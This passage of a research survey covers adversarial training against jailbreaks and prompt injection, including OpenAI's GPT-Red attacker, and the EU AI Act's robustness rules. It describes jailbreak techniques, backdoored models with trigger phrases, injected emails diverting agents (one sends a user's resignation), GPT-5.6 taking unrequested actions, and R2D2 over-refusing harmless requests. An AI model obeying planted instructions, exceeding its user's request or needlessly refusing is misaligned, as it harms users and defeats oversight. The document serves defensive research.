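The perturbations were essential. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, a difference of one request. Computing the perturbations in one step worked about as well as using ten, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

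Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack to a network's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that hidden layers represent text more abstractly, so training there might act more directly on the unwanted behaviour itself and not just on the wording that triggers it.

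Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, documented a complete set-up when they used LAT as a comparison for their own defence:

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ.
2. Run 16 iterations of PGD to find a damaging change δ, with an ℓ2 norm below 6.0, to the model's internal values. The attack acts at four points: the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.
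3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Continue for 500 training steps.

If f is the part of the network before the attack and g the part after it, the objective is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0 of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ) ]

L is the negative log-probability of an answer, so this is CAT's safety loss applied deeper inside the model. Training changes only adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the original ones.

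Sheshadri and colleagues combined hidden-layer and embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B and compared the result with ordinary refusal training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (attacker starts the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
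| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training, which took about a ninth of the compute, produced most of the improvement against three of the four attacks. Training against internal attacks made the most difference for PAIR, because refusal training alone had made PAIR more successful. The absolute success rates may be too high, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader marked as harmful were not harmful.

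### Can impossible inputs stand in for real ones?

Almost no perturbed embedding belongs to a real token, so these methods train on inputs that nobody could type. The perturbations are also too small to reach the embeddings of other words. For Mistral-7B, the limit on perturbation size, ε, was 5% of the average embedding length. If two embeddings have that length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, and the attack could cover only about 3.5% of it. Any protection against real jailbreaks must therefore come from generalisation.

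Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why it might generalise. They studied a much simpler system, a linear transformer that sees N numerical examples in its prompt and predicts the next value. An attacker may alter M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training on embedding perturbations of size ε, the expected error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

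(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. If every σᵢ is 1, raising ε from 0.5 to 1 nearly halves this term.

However, training also changes the embedding matrix. If every singular value doubles along with ε, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 16 and the bound doesn't change. The result therefore explains the benefit of a larger ε only if the embeddings don't grow to match it. It also concerns numerical prediction, where the attacker adds small changes to the examples, but a jailbreak can reword the whole request.

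Experiments give better support. Xhonneux and colleagues tested versions of Gemma-2B and found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this from only four models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a more demanding test on five models that another team had backdoored, training them to drop their safe behaviour when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. Developers can't train on the trigger directly because they don't know what it is. For one model, answers to triggered prompts averaged −12.9 on a separate scoring model, where higher scores are safer. Ordinary preference training raised the average to −8.7, and adding hidden-layer attacks raised it to 2.7. Adding these attacks helped on all five models.

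However, PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral-7B after CAT, and its success rate on Phi-3-Mini did not change. Sheshadri and colleagues also found through manual testing that their Llama-3 model would give harmful instructions when the request looked like a question about school history. R2D2, which trained on real token sequences, had a similar weakness. It blocked every GCG attack in Xhonneux's tests, but 12.5% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers phrased them politely.

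In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may refuse an elaborate optimised attack and then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They distinguish two sources of error. The search may miss the worst change near a training prompt, or the training prompts may cover too little of what people write. CAT and LAT address only the search. Image classifiers also have the second problem when they generalise poorly from training images, but an attacker who can choose any wording can deliberately look for gaps in what a language model's training prompts cover.

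### Covering more kinds of prompt

One remedy is to put real text back into training. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous and discrete attacks and reports much better robustness than training on either kind alone. Hu and colleagues instead generate new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a sequence. They give it the beginning of a harmful answer and have it write prompts that could have led to that answer. For each type of harmful request, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best on the model they are training, and apply CAT to those. The generated prompts were more varied than those from GCG and worked on other models more often.

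In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that LAT's attacks are too uniform. LAT searches for a change that produces one prescribed harmful answer, so the model is repeatedly trained against the same kind of failure. Their method learns many directions, v₁ to v_K, without prescribing any answer. It adds each direction vₖ to the values at an early layer and measures cₖ, the average shift this causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It chooses the directions that maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix with columns c₁ to c_K.

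Rewarding a high nuclear norm favors shifts that are both large and different in direction. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles. Some of the learned directions made the model answer in another language, play a role or write code. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests whichever learned direction is applied, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

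Chen and colleagues compared the methods on seven attacks, scoring how much harmful help the answers contained on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column averages their seven scores:

| Model and training | Seven attacks | Request disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Generated prompts | 8.7 | 19.4 | 15.4% |
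| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Generated prompts | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Generated prompts | 10.9 | 21.4 | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

LAT reduced the average score by more than half on every model but hardly affected requests disguised as code. The code column is the clearest evidence that resistance to internal perturbations can fail to carry over to disguised requests. LAT lowered the score for translated requests on Qwen2.5-7B from 15.8 to 6.4, so they were less of a problem than one would expect from Hu's argument.

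Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to the variety of the attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. A run with 64 similar directions would test this explanation more directly, because going from one direction to 64 changes both the number of directions and their variety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to a model's internal values tests only values close to the original ones.

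### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN keeps the attack and changes how training averages the results. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, were concerned that a plain average hides a few prompts on which the model is still very vulnerable. They minimise

λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of exp( L / (λ + κ) ) )

L is the safety loss on one attacked prompt, r limits how far the weights can move from equal, and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The method recalculates λ for every batch or learns it during training. If two prompts have losses of 0 and 4, the prompt with the higher loss gets 60% of the weight when λ + κ is 10 and 98% when λ + κ is 1.

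On Mistral-7B, four kinds of attack succeeded an average of 85% of the time against the original model, 44.1% after CAPO and 20.6% after CAPO with WARDEN. Adding WARDEN to CAT lowered the rate from 10% to just under 6%. The choice of weighting matters, because attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time against a version with λ fixed at 5, more often than after CAPO without reweighting. WARDEN can only emphasise prompts already in the training data, so it doesn't help with kinds of prompt the data lacks.

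### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. R2D2 over-refused to a lesser degree, answering only 42.5% of Xhonneux's harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". Its harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and it had partly learned to refuse commands whether or not they were harmful.

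Standard benchmarks can miss this. Developers usually run MMLU without the markers that tell a model it is in a conversation, and the model may refuse far more often when those markers are present. After CAT, Mistral-7B lost only 3.6 points on MMLU in Xhonneux's tests. Fu and Wang had another model judge complete answers to ordinary requests against those of an older OpenAI model, and found much larger losses. Their own variant, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix closer together:

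| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
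| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT preserved more usefulness than CAT on two models and less on the other four. The gains may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also used different weights for the safety loss, 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. Changing the strength of the penalty had little consistent effect.

A defence that does not change the model's weights can sometimes do better than latent adversarial training (LAT). Assogba and colleagues shifted selected internal features while the model was running. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method was about as safe as LAT and preserved markedly more usefulness, but LAT was safer on the other three models they tested. LAT also had about twice as much training data.

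WARDEN's results show that a small gain in robustness can come with a large increase in needless refusals. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered the average attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were attacks, that version would prevent about 6 harmful answers and refuse 3,465 harmless requests. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer did more than about 550 times as much damage as a needless refusal. The real threshold should be lower, because the 40 harmless test requests were written to resemble the harmful ones in style. If the model wrongly refused 1% of ordinary requests, the threshold would be about 16 times. The version of WARDEN that recalculates λ for every batch still answered all 40 harmless requests, but attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time.

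## GPT-5.6: a deployed model trained against an automated attacker

Continuous and latent adversarial training simulate attacks by changing numbers inside a model, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial product. OpenAI instead trains its products on text that an attacker could write, generated by another language model. This training mainly targets prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task by planting instructions in content the agent reads. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal.

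### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

An agent receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the text of every page or email it opens as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in an email can be worded exactly like a command, and only the model's training stops the agent from obeying it. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), George Chalhoub of University College London says that this removes the boundary between data and instructions and can turn a helpful agent against its own user.

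OpenAI's models learn an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything a tool returns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training against two ways of subverting this hierarchy. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to extract a PIN that the model must keep secret. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the attack in a web page, email or file that the agent opens while working for an innocent user.

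Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem. Sending an email is harmless in itself and becomes harmful only because a stranger asked for it, so the agent has to work out whose instruction it is following.

There is also much stronger reason to expect real attacks on agents than attacks that use altered road signs. An attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it, and the agent may have access to passwords and payments. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user.

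### Atlas: retraining a browser agent on attacks that worked

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained it against a language model that looks for injections:

1. The attacker model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it meets the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
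3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights according to whether its attacks succeed.
5. OpenAI retrains the agent to ignore the planted instructions, giving priority to attacks that currently defeat it.

Reinforcement learning suits this search because the attacker may not learn whether it succeeded until the agent has taken tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

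The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. It also had an advantage over real attackers because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show outsiders. OpenAI sent the retrained agent to all Atlas users, but its post does not give attack success rates from before and after the update. The post is therefore good evidence that adversarial training has reached a widely used product, though weak evidence of how much the training helped.

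### GPT-Red: an attacker and defenders that train together

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a larger version of this approach in July. GPT-Red learns by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. Several defender models train at the same time as the attacker, so an attack that worked earlier in training may no longer be rewarded.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red can change one part of what the defender reads, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few minor files, but not privileged material such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content where its attack will go. It can also try attacks on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.

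Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets a reward of zero for those.
4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
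5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red replaces PGD's search, but as a trained network it can apply what it learned in one scenario to another. The defender's reward also discourages needless refusals, because a defender that stops work at the first suspicious sentence resists the attack without completing its task.

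*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an attacker and a defender together is hard because several properties of each must improve at once. Wallace's group met one such difficulty early on, when an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker look for attacks specific to each. In one run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the other eight.

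The best evidence for self-play itself comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues trained it against three attackers: a fixed language model with a prompt, the same kind of model that could also test its attacks, and an attacker that learned by self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on direct injections kept out of training. The attacker did worse against unfamiliar defenders when only the attacker was trained than when both sides were.

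The full training run started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The finished GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, including GPT-5.5.

### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The training included these injections alongside ordinary tasks. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, because it deliberately trained that model to have malicious skills.

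It is hard to say how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from GPT-Red, because earlier models had already trained against weaker versions. Wallace and colleagues date this practice to GPT-5.2, while the company's announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the models on known indirect injections. Connectors link an agent to services such as email and calendars, and higher scores are better:

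| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The largest gain on connectors came with GPT-5.2. If the announcement has the right date, GPT-Red's predecessors did not contribute to that gain. The stronger attacks through search and function calls leave more room for improvement, and there the failure rate fell from 30.3% for GPT-5.4 to 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table has no score for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how much of that drop came from GPT-5.6's own training. The connector test is now too easy to rank new models. The August version of Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) again scored 100%, the same as the original GPT-5.5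 Instant.

### What the headline figures count

OpenAI's best-known figures measure quite different things:

| Result | Model under attack | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, against 13% for human testers | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which the attacker succeeded |
| Over 95%, down to below 10% | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attacks of one particular class |
| Six times fewer failures | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the best production model of four months earlier | Failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark |
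| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections that succeeded |

The 84% figure measures how strong the attacker is and is not evidence about GPT-5.6. It comes from OpenAI's copy of a public competition, with scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not trained on. Some of GPT-Red's lead over the human testers came from being able to test attacks on the defender. Without special training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it could not test its attacks, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

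GPT-Red also worked outside simulation, against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included lowering a price and cancelling another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red had discovered the class of attack in the second row. Wallace's group gives more exact figures for it: the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. This is a large improvement on an attack OpenAI knew about and could train against. The sixfold reduction is harder to interpret because the announcement gives neither the failure rates nor the name of the older model. It could be a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

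The 0.05% rate is five successes in 10,000 direct injections. It does not cover indirect injections, which matter more for an agent that reads email and web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections, although the two tests use different tasks.

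Luna, the cheapest model, had the lowest rate here but the worst score on known attacks through search and function calls. Its rate may be low because a less capable agent is less able to carry out an attacker's plan. OpenAI notes that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

GPT-Red's 84% success rate on GPT-5.1 can't be compared directly with its 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. For example, an attacker that makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in eight of them has succeeded in 80% of scenarios but only 0.8% of attempts.

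The difference matters because a real attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 32% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios may resist every attack, so the true figures could be much lower.

### Testing with the attacker that wrote the training data

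GPT-Red supplied training data for GPT-5.6 and also produced several of the tests. A low success rate for GPT-Red may therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, much as image classifiers can overfit to the attack used in training.

To check for this, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept the entire area of agentic coding out of training, along with one dataset from each of the other areas, such as web search. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

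These results show that the training carried over to harder attacks and new tasks, but in the worst case nearly half the attacks still succeeded, far above the 0.05% figure. The researchers selected attacks already known to work, so the rates overstate the danger from a typical injection. Some of the remaining failures also come from grading errors or ambiguous tasks, which no model could get entirely right.

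Attacks written by people provide a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the public competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But these were old attacks replayed, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which attackers who did adapt got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A stronger test would have skilled people, or an attacker trained by another group, adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 itself.

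The jailbreak results suggest that the protection is fairly specific to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol made large gains there, but on OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks it did about as well as recent predecessors. GPT-Red can also write jailbreaks, but it had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image attacks.

No test of this kind could give a guarantee, and prompt injections have no fixed bound like ε. GPT-Red's rules fix where the attack goes and sometimes how long it may be, but the attacker can write almost anything within those limits. A real attacker may also control two web pages instead of one. The measured rates therefore describe how well one strong attacker did under OpenAI's rules, and a better attacker could succeed more often.

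### Capabilities and other safeguards

OpenAI says it tested general capabilities and needless refusals, and that robustness improved without affecting normal capabilities. The announcement gives no figures for this, so readers can't compare it with the losses other researchers measured in small language models. The claim is still plausible, because the defenders' rewards depended on finishing the task and the injections were only part of a much larger training mix.

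An agent that resists instructions from strangers can still go beyond what its user asked for. OpenAI found that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user had not requested, although such actions remained rare.

OpenAI presents adversarial training as one defense among several. In its post on Atlas, the company says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compares it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Atlas asks the user to confirm important actions such as purchases, and it can work without logging in to the user's accounts. OpenAI also uses the attacks it finds to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

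These measures can limit the damage even when the model follows an injected instruction. If confirmation requests stopped nine out of ten successful injections, for example, a success rate of 3.77% would fall to about 0.4%. The competition-style test of GPT-5.6 leaves out such system-level safeguards, so its results probably overstate the risk to users. TechRepublic also recommends giving agents only the access a task requires, checking every tool call against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments and data exports.

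Responding to the Atlas update, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, argued that automated testing catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Eriksen said agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. GPT-5.6's later results weaken the claim about obvious failures, since GPT-Red found attacks that people had missed. The larger point still holds, because a trained model is less likely to obey a planted instruction but may still do so, and it can't carry out the instruction if it lacks the necessary permission.

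### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones.

The published percentages aren't directly comparable. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, says that Astra resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of scenarios with indirect ones. That failure rate is more than double the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would contradict OpenAI's description if both figures came from the same test. More likely, the tests differ in difficulty or in what they count. For GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones in October. Both GPT-6 models remain more vulnerable to indirect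 injections than to direct ones.

Robustness can also decline from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development. OpenAI partly fixed this by changing how the models respond to high-risk requests. The problem involved jailbreaks, not prompt injection, but it shows why developers have to repeat their tests on each new model.

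### Google and Anthropic

Other leading developers also work on resistance to planted instructions. Wallace and colleagues describe a common form of adversarial training that rewards models for resisting attacks written by people, generated by prompted language models or collected from real use, and they cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They object that these collections of attacks are small, so models can learn the particular attacks in them and stay vulnerable to new ones. They group Google's 2025 work on defending its Gemini models with earlier projects that either prompted an attacker or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. These descriptions come from a competitor and don't establish that OpenAI's models are safer.

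Attack success against Anthropic's models varied widely with the agent's task. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding setting. When the same model operated a computer, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded more than half the time, even with extra safeguards. These figures describe the finished model and can't isolate the effect of its training. For the later Claude Opus 5, ctsd gives an indirect-injection failure rate of 4.8%, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had the higher rate even though its automated attacker is the best documented.

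## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

OpenAI chose to train GPT-5.6 on attacks. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be resilient to attacks, but it does not require adversarial training for any system. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, chooses the method.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, university admissions and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

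### Article 15 sets an outcome

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, and lists backups as one remedy. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

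Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine-learning researchers call resistance to deliberate attacks "adversarial robustness", while the Act treats it as cybersecurity and reserves "robustness" for accidental failures. Adversarial training therefore falls under paragraph 5.

That paragraph requires providers to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. Adversarial training is one way to prevent errors on adversarial examples, but the paragraph doesn't name it or any other training method. Recital 76, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives only "security controls" as an example of a suitable measure.

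### How much resistance is "appropriate"?

The Act sets no numerical threshold for resilience, so Nolte and colleagues infer what they can from its other provisions. Providers must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and they may leave some risk if it is acceptable. The wording also seems stricter for accidents than for attacks, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording differs because providers have less control over what attackers do.

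The Act's reference to the state of the art is the best argument that it sometimes requires adversarial training in effect. If attackers can send altered images straight to a classifier, a provider that uses neither adversarial training nor another effective measure would struggle to call its protection appropriate, because adversarial training is the best-supported empirical defence against small alterations. A provider with an effective alternative would have a good case that its protection is appropriate. Article 15 also requires accuracy, which adversarial training often lowers, and in Lechner's robot tests that loss made control less safe. A provider could reasonably cite such a result to justify choosing another defence.

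How to measure robustness is also disputed. Nolte and colleagues describe a common approach that compares accuracy on unaltered and altered inputs and treats a smaller difference as better robustness. This can rank networks in the wrong order. In Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiments, 20-step PGD lowered the accuracy of the standard PGD-trained network by 35.7 points and that of the wide one by 41.5. By this measure the standard network is more robust, although the wide one classified more images correctly both with and without an attack. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose metrics that make their systems look better, and want standards to specify how to select metrics.

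The Act regulates whole systems, while most research on adversarial robustness tests single models. A system also includes sensors, databases, interfaces and the software that prepares inputs. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component and then a combined judgement. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts more weight on the system as a whole, because fixes for weaknesses in a model may not be perfectly effective. The JRC's emphasis fits the evidence better, since even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers fail on about a quarter of attacked images.

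### Article 55 requires adversarial testing

The Act is more specific about general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which have many uses and capabilities that could significantly affect safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Nolte and colleagues, Article 55 requires providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks. Providers must also give the models "adequate" cybersecurity protection.

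For GPT-5.6, running GPT-Red against the finished model and recording the results would count as adversarial testing under Article 55, but the article does not require training the model on GPT-Red's injections. Providers must reduce the systemic risks they find, but they could also do this by monitoring the model, limiting access to it or not releasing it.

It is unclear whether "adequate" protection under Article 55 means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. In English, "adequate" can imply a bare minimum, but Nolte and colleagues note that the German version uses *angemessen* for both words and the French version uses *approprié*, which suggests lawmakers meant the same level. Article 55 also has no explicit equivalent of Article 15's rule on accidental failures. When a provider builds a general-purpose model with systemic risk into a high-risk system, both sets of requirements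 apply.

### When the rules apply

Chapter V of the AI Act, which includes Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 15's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Parliament and the Council attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

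A provider that has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a face-identification system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without complying with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

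The amendment also moved machinery, which would probably include a commercial version of Lechner's robot, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, will give some products another way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting those in Article 15 to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

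### The draft cybersecurity standard

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its broad requirements into concrete ones. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but they then have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

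*prEN 18282*, a draft standard from CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee (CEN/CLC/JTC 21), covers attacks on AI. According to its scope, which repeats Article 15's list of attacks, the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. Providers first identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures under the Act's five headings, from "prevent" to "control". One clause covers adversarial testing, including the choice of relevant attacks and what the attacker knows, and a later clause covers acceptance criteria.

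The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This is narrower than Article 15, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer's example of a bag over a stop sign would fall outside the draft's definition, but it might still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that tested only small pixel changes could miss attacks that the law covers.

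Even if the final standard recommended adversarial training, the draft's principles would let a provider use another measure where that technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. The principles also state that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. This matches the JRC's view that standards cannot mandate concrete security measures in advance for every system, but can set security objectives and ways to test them.

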